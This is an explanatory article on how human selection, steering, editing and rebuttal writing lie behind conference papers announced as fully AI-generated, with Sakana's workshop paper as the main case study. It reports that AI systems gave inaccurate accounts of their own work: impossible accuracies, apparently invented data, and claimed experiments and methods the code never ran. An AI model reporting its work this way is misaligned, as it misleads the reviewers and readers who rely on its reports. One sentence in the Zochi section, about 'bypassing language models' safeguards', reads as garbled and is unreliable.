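# Human selection and editing behind accepted papers described as fully AI-generated

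## What does "fully AI-generated" mean, and where can people step in?

Since early 2025, several companies have announced that an AI system carried out research from start to finish and that the resulting paper passed peer review, in which other researchers judge a manuscript before a conference or journal accepts it. These announcements rest on the end-to-end claim that an AI system did everything, from the idea to the finished manuscript, without human help. The papers are all about AI, a field where experiments are usually computer programs and don't require a laboratory.

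"Fully AI-generated" usually means that an AI system produced all of a paper's text and figures. Such a paper can still owe its acceptance to people. Suppose a system writes twenty papers and reviewers would accept only one of them. A researcher who reads all twenty and submits the good one has written nothing, but without that selection, a single submission would most likely have been rejected. How much credit the system deserves for an acceptance depends on what people did, and most of that isn't visible in the paper.

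### How an AI system writes a paper

The best documented of these systems is The AI Scientist, developed by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built around existing large language models (LLMs), the kind used in chatbots. A program sends the models written instructions, called prompts, and passes their output to the next step.

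A user starts by naming a research area. The system proposes ideas, each with a title, a hypothesis and an experiment plan, then searches the scientific literature and drops any idea too similar to published work.

Next it writes code, runs it and reads the results. The newer version, AI Scientist-v2, tries several variants of an experiment in parallel. If a variant crashes, the system marks it as buggy and may try to repair it. A model picks the more promising of the working variants to develop further. The search has four stages: a first working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations (tests that remove one component at a time to see what it contributed). A run is one complete execution of the experiments from a given idea. Two runs of the same idea can end differently because they start from different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.

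The system also plots the data, and a model that can read images checks the plots for faults such as missing legends. A language model then writes the paper in a conference format and adds references from a literature search. Each write-up is one complete manuscript, and a single run can produce many.

Finally, an Automated Reviewer grades the write-up. A model writes five independent reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and then merges them into a verdict. Yamada and colleagues measured its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) at 69% on past conference papers. Human committees scored 66% in a 2021 experiment that sent the same NeurIPS submissions to two committees, though the two figures come from different sets of papers. A program like this can also serve as a selector, the person or program that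 decides which output to keep.

The system takes from several hours to more than 15 hours to produce a complete paper. Jeff Clune, one of its creators, put the cost at around $140 per paper in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*. At that price, a team can generate dozens of papers and choose three to submit.

*AI4Research* (2025), a survey of the field, describes broadly similar workflows for two other systems, Carl (from the start-up Autoscience Institute) and Zochi (from the company Intology). Another system, FARS (Fully Automated Research System), from the company Analemma, divides the work into ideas, planning, experiments and writing. According to *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the system turns every proposal that passes its automatic quality gate into a paper.

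### How peer review works

The most prestigious venues in machine learning are conferences, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the top three. According to ICLR's guide for its 2026 reviewers, researchers bid for papers they would like to judge, read the ones they are assigned, and write reviews that recommend acceptance or rejection. They also give each paper a score, which for 2026 ranged from 0 to 10 with 6 as the acceptance threshold. The authors then reply in writing, which is called the rebuttal. For about three weeks, authors may revise the paper and reviewers may raise or lower their scores, so the rebuttal can change the outcome. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, collects the final recommendations, and more senior chairs help settle borderline cases.

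Review practice varies a little between conferences. ICML, another of the top three, planned for authors and reviewers to exchange three messages in 2026, each up to 5,000 characters long. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, each paper gets three reviews and a meta-review, which gives an area chair's overall judgement, according to ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*.

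Most submissions are not accepted. In a retrospective on its review process, ICLR (2026) reported accepting 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. Among the 13,763 papers that stayed in long enough to receive a decision, the rate was 39%. ACL (2025) accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions for its main conference, about one in five.

Workshops are easier to get into than the main conferences they run alongside, and they typically take preliminary, less polished work. Sakana submitted to an ICLR 2025 workshop that accepted 70% of papers, compared with 32% at the main conference. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that even a mediocre graduate student would get one paper in three into a venue like that.

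### Where people can act

People can step in before the system has produced anything. Someone picks the topic and the venue, writes the prompts and decides which datasets the system can use. The venue determines the standard the paper must meet, and the topic affects how well the paper suits its reviewers. Sakana's team, for example, prompted The AI Scientist with the theme of a workshop that welcomes negative results. The system can load data from one large public repository by itself, but a person has to download any other data and write instructions for using it. Readers of the finished paper can see the venue, the topic and the name of the dataset, but not who proposed them or what wording they used.

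The system then returns a list of ideas, often far more than anyone could submit. Keeping one and dropping the rest is curation, which means human choice among a system's outputs without changing their content. The person judges which idea suits the venue and which one the system can carry out. The finished paper doesn't show this choice, because a paper presents one idea and has no customary place to report the denominator, the number of ideas, runs or write-ups from which the submission came.

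People can also select among runs. Some runs crash, and others finish but test something other than the hypothesis, so a person who keeps the run that worked supplies quality control that the system lacked. This does little harm to the science if the person chooses a run because its code is sound, but picking the one with the best-looking numbers can make a chance result look like a real finding. Readers would need the logs of the discarded runs to know why the person kept a particular run.

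People can also steer the system while it works, by giving instructions or signals that change what it does next. In *pAI/MSc*, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) present a paper-writing system whose stated goal is to cut such steering by orders of magnitude, and they disclaim full automation. Steering and curation can overlap, and neither shows in the manuscript. AI News (2025) reported that Carl's developers gave it "continue" or "stop" signals at certain stages. A stop signal is also a form of curation, because it removes a project that might have become a bad paper.

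After the experiments, a person can choose which write-up to submit. Manuscripts generated from the same results differ, and some have broken references, missing figures or too many pages. Someone can submit a clean one without editing it, but reviewers then don't see the faults that would show how the system usually writes. Readers may wrongly conclude that the system usually produces clean papers.

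Editing is any change a person makes to a manuscript's text, figures, citations or layout. It can be as light as correcting a margin or as heavy as adding a section. People drew the figures for Zochi's paper and corrected Carl's citations. The ICLR 2026 programme chairs rejected outright every paper in which they confirmed an invented reference, so fixing a single citation might save a submission. Readers can't tell from the published text which sentences people edited. ICLR now asks authors to disclose significant use of LLMs, but authors can disclose that a model helped write a paper without describing what people changed afterwards.

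Checking means reading the code, rerunning experiments and comparing the manuscript with the data. Without these checks, a paper can report false results. When Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues gave AI Scientist-v2 a task with deliberate noise in the data, the system reported accuracies of 95% and sometimes 100%, which the noise made impossible. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, the system seems at times to have made up data and described them as the original set.

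If a check finds no errors, the paper stays the same, but the authors have grounds to submit it. If it finds one, someone has to correct the text (editing), send the system back to work (steering) or drop the paper (curation). Readers never see the dropped papers. Shah wants journals and conferences to audit the logs and code because they show the process, which the finished text does not.

People can also step in after submission, by writing the rebuttal. They can clear up a misunderstanding or defend a weak experiment, and reviewers may raise their scores in response. Intology's staff wrote the rebuttal for Zochi's paper themselves, whereas Sakana's workshop papers were reviewed without one. Rebuttals aren't part of the manuscript, so someone who reads only the paper will see at most their effects, such as a revised paragraph or an extra table.

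### Three claims that announcements merge

Anyone with both the system's output and the submitted paper could test the claim that no human edited it by comparing the two. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) makes this claim, "without any modifications from humans", and also says that people supplied the broad topic and picked the three papers. These statements are consistent because selecting papers doesn't change their text. In a later summary, Sakana AI shortened the description to "unedited, fully AI-generated papers", a phrase that doesn't mention the selection.

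"No human took part" is a claim about the whole process, and read strictly, it is false for all the main cases, because people at least chose the field. Descriptions of the papers often come close to making this claim anyway. Scientific American described a paper written "without human involvement", then mentioned the researchers' topic prompt a paragraph later. Intology's *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025* credits the system with being the first to "independently pass peer review" at a top-ranked conference, but also mentions the human rebuttal. Autoscience's founder, Eliot Cowan, spoke to Buntz (2025) of "legitimate, end-to-end AI-generated research" in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper*, while Undark noted "varying levels of human input" in Carl's papers. Tang and colleagues are more careful. They say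 FARS works "without human intervention during execution", which leaves room for the nine starting topics its developers supplied.

The claim that a system can reliably do this alone is about its base rate, the share of its write-ups that reviewers would accept if its developers submitted all of them. One accepted paper shows that the system can produce an acceptable paper at least once, with whatever help it had. Estimating the base rate, even roughly, also requires knowing how many write-ups the system produced. Yamada and colleagues do not claim that The AI Scientist can reliably do this alone. They write that it falls short of the standard for top conferences and does not consistently meet the workshop standard either.

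The later paper *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) uses stronger language. It describes a system that starts from a problem set by a human expert, proceeds "without human intervention" and earns higher average ratings than human-written papers. Those ratings came from AI reviewers, so they do not show how often human reviewers would accept the system's work.

Most of the public evidence comes from four systems. Sakana, Autoscience and Intology sent papers to conference or workshop reviewers. Analemma started its system, FARS, on 12 February 2026, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), a study of human oversight that used FARS's output. Analemma then asked volunteers to review the papers, and they rated most of them below the acceptance threshold.

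| System | Venue or review process | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 (Sakana AI) | "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshop at ICLR 2025 | Announced March 2025 |
| Carl (Autoscience Institute) | Tiny Papers track, then a full-length workshop paper, at ICLR 2025 | Reported March and April 2025 |
| Zochi (Intology) | Main conference of ACL 2025 | 2025 |
| FARS (Analemma) | Volunteer reviewers, outside any conference | 21 March to 12 April 2026 |

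## How was Sakana's accepted workshop paper chosen?

Sakana's team submitted three papers to the ICLR 2025 workshop, and reviewers scored one above the acceptance threshold. The team had picked those three from 161 ideas, 30 runs and 37 write-ups. Yamada and colleagues first published the full counts in 2026, in a supplement to their paper on The AI Scientist. Sakana had described the selection twice before, in March and April 2025, and the three accounts don't entirely agree.

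### Fitting the system to the workshop

The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), is for papers on the limitations of deep learning, including methods that did worse than their inventors hoped. In its March 2025 announcement, Sakana AI said it wanted a venue with a broad scope, since most workshops stick to one topic. It also defended the focus on negative results, arguing that science needs a place to publish failed experiments. That may well be right, but the choice also meant that the system could produce a suitable paper without beating existing methods, which reviewers at many venues expect a new method to do. The accepted paper reports a method that didn't work.

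According to Yamada and colleagues, the team submitted to no other venue, so there are no earlier rejections to count. The team agreed with the organisers to send only three papers, to avoid overburdening the reviewers, which meant it could not submit most of what the system wrote.

The team writes in the main text of the 2026 paper that it adapted the system by "simply prompting" it with the workshop's theme. The prompts that Yamada and colleagues print in their supplement are much more detailed. In one, they tell the model that it is looking to publish at ICBINB and advise it on each section of the manuscript. The abstract should highlight a challenge or pitfall, the introduction can present negative results or partial improvements, and if a method brings no clear improvement, the model should discuss the lessons learned. The statement of author contributions credits Robert Lange, one of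 the lead authors, with having "tailored the paper generation pipeline to the workshop".

This advice may have mattered, because the ICBINB prompt gave the model an acceptable way to report that a method had failed. The accepted paper began as an idea titled "Enhancing Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks via Compositional Regularization", and the method was expected to succeed. The finished paper is titled "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization", which is fair because the method did fail. But an older version of the system, working from more general instructions, once reported a slightly worse result as a "3.3% improvement".

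For one of the three papers, people also supplied the data. The workshop encouraged real-world applications, so the team chose several datasets from Kaggle, a website that hosts public data, including one on crop pests and one of chest X-rays. The team also changed the prompt for generating ideas to emphasise finance, psychology, agriculture, environmental science and public health. From the 136 resulting ideas, it chose one that suited the pest dataset.

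That is the order of events in the supplement's section on selection. According to a note next to the pest paper, however, the team selected the idea first and then downloaded "a relevant dataset". The order matters because, in the first version, the data people had at hand helped decide which idea survived. The team also cut the dataset to a tenth of its size to speed up the experiments.

### From 161 ideas to three papers

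The table below gives the counts from the supplement, where Yamada and colleagues call the runs "experiments". Each arrow points from the number the system generated to the number the team kept. The reviewers' scores come from *The AI Scientist*, Sakana AI's online repository for the workshop experiment.

| Submitted paper | Topic area | Ideas | Runs | Write-ups | Reviewer scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
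| Compositional regularization | Core machine learning | 25* → 1 | 8 → 1 | 24 → 1 | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
| Label noise | Core machine learning | 25* → 1 | 6 → 1 | 7 → 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |
| Pest detection | Applied machine learning | 136 → 1 | 16 → 1 | 6 → 1 | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 |
| Total | | 161 → 3 | 30 → 3 | 37 → 3 | One paper above the bar | |

*Both core papers came from the same pool of 25 ideas, so the total counts that pool once.

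The team applied a different filter at each stage. The first, "idea alignment", removed 158 of the 161 ideas. People checked whether each idea fitted the workshop's call for papers and whether current language models could realistically carry it out. Judging feasibility takes some experience with the system. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the system often produces very similar ideas, and that its more creative ones are often too hard for it to implement correctly.

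Yamada, Lange and colleagues (April 2025) add in their technical report on AI Scientist-v2 that they looked for potentially interesting ideas in distinct research directions, and that choosing early helped them manage computing resources. By this account, only the three chosen ideas went on to experiments. Nobody knows how many of the others would have led to an acceptable paper.

The second filter, "experimental execution", removed 27 of the 30 runs. The team dropped a run if its code produced errors, if the experiment didn't faithfully reflect the hypothesis, or if it had no successful result in its first two stages, prototyping and tuning. People therefore used their own scientific judgement to check whether experiments matched their hypotheses.

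According to the contributions statement, three authors (Yutaro Yamada, Lange and Shengran Hu) "read and validated" many generated papers to select the submissions, and also checked the code. Cong Lu and Jeff Clune evaluated submissions too. None of this work changed the text of the manuscripts, but it took a lot of expert reading. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, an abstract for the same ICBINB workshop, the team called verifying the system's output "time-intensive".

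The third filter, "paper polish", removed 34 of the 37 write-ups. People looked for:

- question marks where citations should be
- raw file paths in place of figures
- manuscripts that were too long or too short for a workshop that expected four pages
- unclear figure legends
- figures that appeared in both the main text and the appendix

Some of these faults have trivial causes. For instance, a citation breaks when its label in the text doesn't match the one in the reference list. A person could correct that in a minute, but the team says it corrected nothing and looked for a better draft instead.

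The counts don't show whether the 24 write-ups for the accepted paper all came from the one run that the team kept or were spread over all eight runs. For the pest paper, the system produced only six write-ups from 16 runs, so at least ten runs produced no manuscript. The table also leaves out the system's own choices between versions of the code during each run.

There may have been one more human input. In March 2025, Sakana AI wrote that it had "encouraged" the system to repeat each experiment in the papers several times, to make the results statistically sounder. This was steering if someone asked for the repetitions after seeing the results. But the remark may only describe the system's design, since the system automatically reruns its best experiments with new random seeds at the end of each stage. This reading is also suggested by one of the standard prompts, which includes an instruction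 not to criticise a lack of statistical rigour because "we'll take care of that later".

### The scores and the missing final decision

Reviewers judged 43 papers, including Sakana's three. They knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing papers that might be AI-generated.

The compositional regularization paper received an average review score of 6.33, which placed it in the top 45% of submissions, or around nineteenth. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so the paper was comfortably above the acceptance threshold. Reviewers liked how clearly it showed that the method had failed, but they asked for a better explanation of the reasons for expecting the method to work.

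The reviewer who gave the 7 reported a confidence of 4 out of 5, but one of the two who gave a 6 reported a 2, which on the workshop's form means it is "quite likely" that the reviewer did not understand central parts of the paper. The third review isn't public because, according to Yamada and colleagues, the reviewer never answered the request for permission.

One reviewer gave the pest paper a 7 and recommended acceptance, another gave it a 4, and the third gave it a 3 and called it a clear rejection. Every reviewer of the label noise paper gave it a 3. One thought it was unfinished and pointed to missing references and unreadable figures.

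The workshop never formally accepted the best of the three papers. Before submitting, the team had arranged with the organisers and the ICLR leadership to withdraw any successful paper, to avoid setting a precedent before researchers had agreed on rules for AI-generated work. The team withdrew the paper after the reviews came in, and the organisers skipped the meta-review, so they never made a final decision.

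Sakana described the paper's likely acceptance more confidently over time. In March 2025, Sakana AI noted that the organisers could in theory still have rejected the paper. A month later, Yamada and colleagues wrote that it would have been accepted if a human had written it. The 2026 paper attributes that judgement to the organisers, who said the paper would "in all likelihood" have been accepted had the team not withdrawn it. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*, an account from one of the institutions involved, also reports that the organisers confirmed this. Given the paper's rank, they were probably right. Still, the most exact wording is in the 2026 abstract, which refers to passing "the first round of peer review".

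### What the filters missed

In their section on selection, Yamada and colleagues credit all three submitted papers with "conceptual soundness, experimental rigor, and professional presentation". The team's own reviews, later in the same supplement, are much harsher. The team scored the accepted paper 5 out of 10 as a workshop paper, a borderline accept, and the other two 3, a rejection. It also gave both rejected papers the lowest grade for presentation. It judged all three too weak for ICLR's main conference.

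The accepted paper is about a small neural network that reads sums such as "3+4" one symbol at a time and predicts the answer. The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type that keeps a running summary of what it has read, called the hidden state. The paper's proposal is to penalise the network during training whenever this summary changes a lot from one symbol to the next:

total loss = prediction error + λ × average of ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖²

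Here hₜ is the hidden state after symbol t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty was meant to help the network learn to build answers from reusable parts, so that it could handle combinations it had never seen, an ability called compositional generalization. In the experiments, the penalty brought no clear benefit and sometimes lowered accuracy.

The most serious flaw is that the test data overlaps with the training data. The system wrote that its 200 test expressions were "not seen during training", but the team inspected the code and found that the program drew these and the 1,000 training expressions at random from the same small set, without removing repeats. Each expression consists of two digits from 1 to 9 and an operator, so there are only 81 possibilities per operator. When the team generated the data ten more times with addition and multiplication, an average of about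 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

Even this figure looks too low. Two operators allow 162 different expressions, and 1,000 random draws have only about a 0.2% chance of missing any particular one ((161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰), so roughly 99.8% of the test questions should also appear in the training data. Counting each repeated expression only once does give 57%, because 200 draws from 162 possibilities yield about 115 different expressions, and 115 divided by 200 is 57.5%. With all four basic operators, the overlap would still be around 95%. The paper draws conclusions about combinations the network has never seen, but its test contained hardly any such combinations.

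The code also differs from the paper's description because it applies the penalty to the embeddings, not the hidden states. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the LSTM processes it. A symbol has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so penalising differences between neighbours pushes the embeddings of, say, "3" and "+" closer together. This could make the symbols harder to tell apart and might explain some of the lost accuracy. The team criticised the paper's description as vague and misleading. The reviewer who gave the highest score had praised the idea of "squeezing" the hidden state, but the program never did this, and nobody could have known that from the manuscript alone.

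Other mistakes were visible in the paper itself. The system tested a version of the network with an attention mechanism, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input. It wrote that this version performed about as well as the original, but its chart shows the version with attention at 100% accuracy, far above the original. When the team reran both networks, the version with attention reached 100% and the original 85%. The team then replaced the digits with numbers from 10 to 19, and accuracy fell to 56% and 0%, respectively. They concluded that the original task had been too easy. Neither of the two published reviews mentions the contradiction between the text and the chart.

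The paper also has smaller errors. It credits the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of its inventors, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who published it in 1997. A caption describes falling accuracy where the chart shows rising error, and the appendix lists settings that the experiments didn't use.

The experiments were also much narrower than the original idea. The system's plan included SCAN and COGS, two standard tests of compositional generalization, followed by machine translation and a task that turns sentences into formal queries. The finished paper uses only arithmetic problems. The second filter was supposed to remove experiments that didn't reflect their hypotheses, but this one passed.

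It also let through two papers that describe work the system never did. The label noise paper is about how wrong labels in the training data affect calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The system wrote that temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, had helped only a little, but the code defines this method and never uses it. The paper also reports 100 passes through the training data, when the real number was 20 or 30.

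In the pest paper, the system claimed to have studied training on several datasets together, but it had trained a separate model on each one. Its earlier code for training a single model on all of them didn't run successfully, so it used the simpler version. The manuscript also gives the pest dataset's size as 25,126 images, but the experiments used about 2,500 after the team cut it down.

Both rejected papers still had question marks in place of some citations, and the label noise paper repeated figures from its main text in the appendix. The third filter was meant to catch these faults. The published counts don't show whether people overlooked them or had no clean draft to choose among the seven label noise drafts and six pest drafts. The code reviews in the supplement are undated, so it is also unclear whether the team knew about the overlapping test data when it submitted the accepted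 paper.

### Three accounts of the selection

The only human choices Sakana AI mentioned in its March 2025 announcement were the broad topic and the final three papers, which it picked for quality and diversity. It didn't say how many papers people had picked from, or that they had also chosen among ideas and runs.

The April report supplied many of the missing details. Yamada and colleagues described two batches of about twenty ideas, one on core machine learning and one on applications. They ran each of the three chosen ideas several times with different random seeds, which produced one manuscript per seed, and submitted the best. They regard these choices as managing the process, not as intervening in the research. They said they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives peer review, and left how often it can do so for later work.

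The 2026 paper is the first to give full counts, which are in its supplement. Its main text says that people "manually filtered" the output at every stage.

| | March 2025 announcement | April 2025 report | 2026 paper and supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | No mention of a choice | Two batches of about twenty | Pools of 25 and 136 |
| Runs | No mention of a choice | Several per idea | 8, 6 and 16 |
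| Write-ups | No number | One per run | 24, 7 and 6 |
| Basis for the final choice | Quality and diversity | Coherence and scientific quality | Correct formatting |

The counts of ideas roughly agree for the first batch ("around twenty" and 25) but not for the second ("roughly twenty" and 136). The numbers of write-ups also conflict. One manuscript per run would have meant eight drafts of the compositional regularization paper, but the supplement lists 24, so a reader of the April report would have underestimated how many drafts the accepted paper was chosen from. Its pool was by far the largest of the three, but three papers are too few to tell whether that helped it get accepted.

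The accounts also differ on what the team looked for in a draft. If people checked only the formatting, they removed visibly broken manuscripts but didn't judge the science at this stage, and they would have needed another criterion to choose between two clean drafts. If they looked for "scientific quality", according to the April report, they were doing some of the reviewers' work in advance.

Sakana's accepted workshop paper was one of 24 drafts. Readers have to open the supplement to the 2026 paper to learn this, because Sakana AI left the counts out when it announced that paper on its website.

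## What did people write, draw or correct in papers by other systems?

Sakana's team chose among many drafts but did not edit the text. Autoscience and Intology, the companies behind Carl and Zochi, both report that their staff edited manuscripts before review. Intology's staff also defended the paper to the reviewers. Most of what outsiders know about this help comes from the two companies, and some comes from Sakana, a competitor that wanted to be first.

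### Carl's first papers

Autoscience submitted four papers to ICLR 2025 workshops, which accepted three. The first acceptances came from the Tiny Papers track. People gave the most help with the first paper by Carl, Autoscience's system. They helped write the related-work section and refined the language. According to AI News, which relayed the company's account in March 2025, the team updated Carl before the later submissions and no longer had to do either task.

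The related-work section compares a paper with earlier research and is usually where the authors argue that their idea is new. Reviewers who know the field read it closely, because an earlier paper it overlooks can disprove that claim. Helping with this section is therefore a bigger contribution than its length suggests.

For all of Autoscience's papers, people corrected the citations and formatting. According to AI News, they made sure that references were "correctly cited and formatted". This could mean that they only put references into the required style, which anyone can do. It could also mean that they replaced references that didn't exist or didn't support the sentence they were attached to, which requires knowing the literature well enough to find better ones.

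People also copied and pasted model output by hand for Carl, which sometimes relied on newer OpenAI models that had no API (the interface through which one program calls another). This contribution was trivial if they pasted everything unchanged, but they were also selecting if they read the answers first and asked again when one looked poor.

The company's staff gave the "continue" and "stop" signals to save computing power. AI News writes that the signals did not influence "the specifics of the research itself". That may be true of the projects that went ahead.

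Autoscience's staff then reviewed every line of Carl's code, reran the experiments and assessed whether the ideas were new. Researchers from institutions such as MIT, Stanford and Berkeley verified the work at a hackathon, and the papers were also checked for plagiarism and faulty citations. Workshop reviewers normally see only the manuscript, so Carl's papers had passed a stricter examination before peer review began. Such checking is good scientific practice and makes the results more believable.

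AI News doesn't report how many papers failed these checks. Founder Eliot Cowan told Buntz in April 2025 that the company sometimes produced more papers than its staff could read. He was talking about internal studies, some perhaps more recent than the submissions, but the company probably had more than four candidates to submit.

### Sakana's description of Carl

Sakana AI called Carl's papers "partially AI-generated" in a footnote to its announcement. Scientific American reports that Autoscience maintains workshops accepted Carl's papers before The AI Scientist's. By that account, Sakana had a reason to make this distinction, since it could claim the first acceptance only if Carl's papers didn't count as fully AI-generated.

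Sakana's footnote lists the same jobs as AI News and quotes Autoscience's technical report for most of them, so Sakana had a basis for saying that people helped. But Sakana doesn't mention that people worked on the related-work section and the language only for the first paper. Sakana also says that humans needed to "write" the related-work section. That word isn't in the quotation from Autoscience, and AI News says that staff helped craft the section.

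Yamada and colleagues (2026) say that people wrote the related-work section and "manually edited several sections of the papers submitted by Carl". This is roughly accurate for the first paper, but they don't distinguish it from the later ones, for which Autoscience acknowledges only human work on citations and formatting.

Sakana AI's other criticism, made in the footnote, is that the Tiny Papers track had lower requirements than most workshop tracks, and that its reviewers on average recommended rejecting Carl's papers. According to the footnote, the organisers accepted them anyway because they wanted the track to be inclusive. Sakana AI cites Autoscience's own report and links to published reviews of two papers, so making this up would have been risky. If the account is right, the editing may not have mattered much, because most reviewers were still unconvinced by the edited papers.

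In a comparison that Buntz reported, Autoscience cited Carl's higher acceptance rate (three of four papers, against Sakana's one of three), the meta-review of Carl's papers, and Sakana's choice of a workshop for negative results. The point about meta-review is correct, since Sakana withdrew its paper before that stage. The difference in acceptance rates means very little, because the venues had different standards and the sample is small. If the four acceptances were assigned at random among the seven papers, Carl would get at least three of them 37% of the time (13 of the 35 possible combinations).

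### Carl's full-length paper

In April 2025, Autoscience announced that another ICLR workshop had accepted a full-length paper by an improved version of Carl. The paper, "Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations", is about using a language model's early internal signals to predict whether it will refuse a request. Buntz reports that, according to the company, people made only minor edits to citations and formatting.

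People contributed much less to this manuscript than to that of Carl's first paper. But the declaration covers only edits, so people may still have given stop signals, pasted in output or rerun the experiments, all of which were part of the company's routine a few weeks earlier.

The paper also grew out of an idea in one of Carl's first submissions. Buntz doesn't say who decided to develop that idea, or whether anyone used the earlier reviews to improve it. Someone who reads several sets of reviews and sends the most promising idea back to the system makes an important research decision, even if they don't edit the manuscript.

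In a March 2026 press release about new funding, Autoscience wrote that its "autonomous lab" had been the first AI system to produce a peer-reviewed research paper, and gave an ICLR 2025 workshop as the venue. The release doesn't mention the human editing that the company had described earlier, although the claim to be first depends on Carl's early papers, including the one that people helped to write.

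### Zochi's workshop papers

Intology also started with workshops at ICLR 2025. One of its papers there, *Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-tuning for Adaptive Large Language Models* (Zhou, 2025), proposes a way to adapt a language model to several tasks by training a tiny number of additional parameters. Andy Zhou of Intology is the only named author. Readers learn only in the acknowledgements that Zochi, Intology's AI system, came up with the hypothesis, ran the experiments and wrote the text.

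According to the acknowledgements, human experts checked the results and the code, and people made the "final edits" and drew the diagram, which is the paper's only figure. It shows where in the model the new parameters act and how a small network, called the router, selects which of them to use for a given input. Zhou explains the same things in the text with several equations, but many reviewers will have looked at the diagram first.

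"Final edits" could mean anything from correcting punctuation to rewriting the introduction. The acknowledgements are still unusually clear for a paper of this kind, because they separate Zochi's work from the human work and appear in the paper itself.

Sakana's description of Zochi is harsher. Yamada and colleagues (2026) quote Intology's description of the process as a "human-AI collaboration" and add, in their own judgement, that it required "substantial human intervention during paper generation". In their earlier technical report, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) used milder wording, referring to "varying degrees of human oversight" in both Carl and Intology's system.

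Zhou doesn't mention any intervention while Zochi was working in the acknowledgements, but doesn't rule it out either. Intology later gave some support to Sakana's reading when it announced the ACL paper. It described the newer Zochi as a substantial advance over the versions behind the workshop papers and said that the new one needed people only while preparing the manuscript, which suggests that people had previously stepped in at other points too. So Sakana is probably right that the workshop papers involved collaboration, though it's unclear how much people contributed.

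According to *Zochi (Intology)*, an online profile of the system, Intology's public technical report covers an earlier version. The report therefore doesn't settle how the ACL paper was produced.

### Zochi's ACL paper

The ACL acceptance is the strongest of these results, because a main conference is far more selective than a workshop. Intology's announcement (also on LessWrong as *Zochi publishes a paper*) reports a meta-review score of 4, which placed the paper in the top 8.2% of submissions. People supplied the research area, bypassing language models' safeguards. Intology credits Zochi with choosing a direction within it, developing the method, running all the experiments and writing the text.

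Intology describes more human work towards the end of its announcement than at the beginning. It first says that people are involved only in preparing the manuscript, typically by making figures, formatting citations and making "minor fixes". A little later, it limits their work to figures and minor formatting. Towards the end, it adds that its staff reviewed the paper internally several times, verified all the results and code before submission, corrected writing errors as well as formatting, and wrote the rebuttal by hand "without the involvement of our system".

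Intology openly says that people checked Zochi's results and answered reviewers, which goes beyond preparing the manuscript. This fits poorly with its claim that Zochi passed peer review "independently". The word might be fair for the experiments, if people did supply only the research area. It is least accurate for the peer review, because people prepared the paper for the reviewers and then answered them.

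Human researchers also get help with their papers from colleagues who read drafts and supervisors who suggest better figures. Intology compares Zochi with PhD students, who often need several years to publish at such a conference. But if a supervisor had drawn a student's figures, checked all the code and written the entire rebuttal, the supervisor would normally be a co-author, and few people would say that the student had passed peer review independently.

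An ICLR workshop had already accepted a preliminary version of the ACL paper. Intology writes that Zochi then improved the design and ran more comprehensive experiments, but doesn't say who chose the project for further work or whether the workshop reviews influenced the changes. The preliminary version came from one of the earlier systems, so any human help with it would have carried over into the ACL paper. This makes it harder to accept that people contributed "only" a research area.

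Intology submitted only one paper to ACL because it considered that paper valuable enough to publish and didn't want to overwhelm the reviewers. Intology therefore selected the paper, but its announcement doesn't give the number of papers it chose from.

### The rebuttal

At ACL, as at ICLR, the rebuttal comes early enough to change the decision. In one review cycle, ACL Rolling Review scheduled author-reviewer discussion for 22 to 25 November and meta-reviews for 28 November to 6 December. Zochi's score of 4 is from the meta-review stage.

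Suppose a reviewer suspects that a comparison is unfair because the older method had less computing time. If the authors can show that both methods had the same amount, that answers the objection, and a borderline paper may be accepted. Besides writing well, the authors have to work out which objection matters most, find the evidence and concede the points they can't defend.

Intology's announcement doesn't include the scores from before the rebuttal, so it's unclear whether the human reply helped get the paper accepted or the reviewers already liked it. A rise in scores after the rebuttal would suggest that the reply helped, but wouldn't prove it, since reviewers also change their minds after reading one another's comments.

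People have decent reasons to write the rebuttal themselves. Reviewers are volunteers, and some would resent arguing with a program. Intology's staff were also responsible for what the paper said, as its official authors. Still, the ACL acceptance is no evidence that Zochi can defend its own work, which is a normal part of getting a paper into a main conference.

### How small corrections can matter

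Both companies describe most of their edits as minor. Those edits may well have changed few words, but even a short edit can remove a major reason for rejection.

Citations are the clearest example. An invented reference was enough for rejection at ICLR 2026 once the programme chairs had confirmed it. Other reviewers have been less strict or less attentive. According to *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), about 300 papers at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics contain invented references, including some accepted at ACL 2025, which also accepted Zochi's paper. Zochi's paper might therefore have been accepted even with a few bad citations. Correcting them took little effort, lowered the risk of rejection, and removed a typical sign that a language model had written the text.

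A broken citation, which prints as a question mark, is less serious because the source may exist, but it makes a paper look unfinished. Autoscience and Intology allowed themselves to fix such errors, and Sakana didn't. Sakana's test was harder in this respect, though its team had many more drafts to choose from than the other two companies have disclosed.

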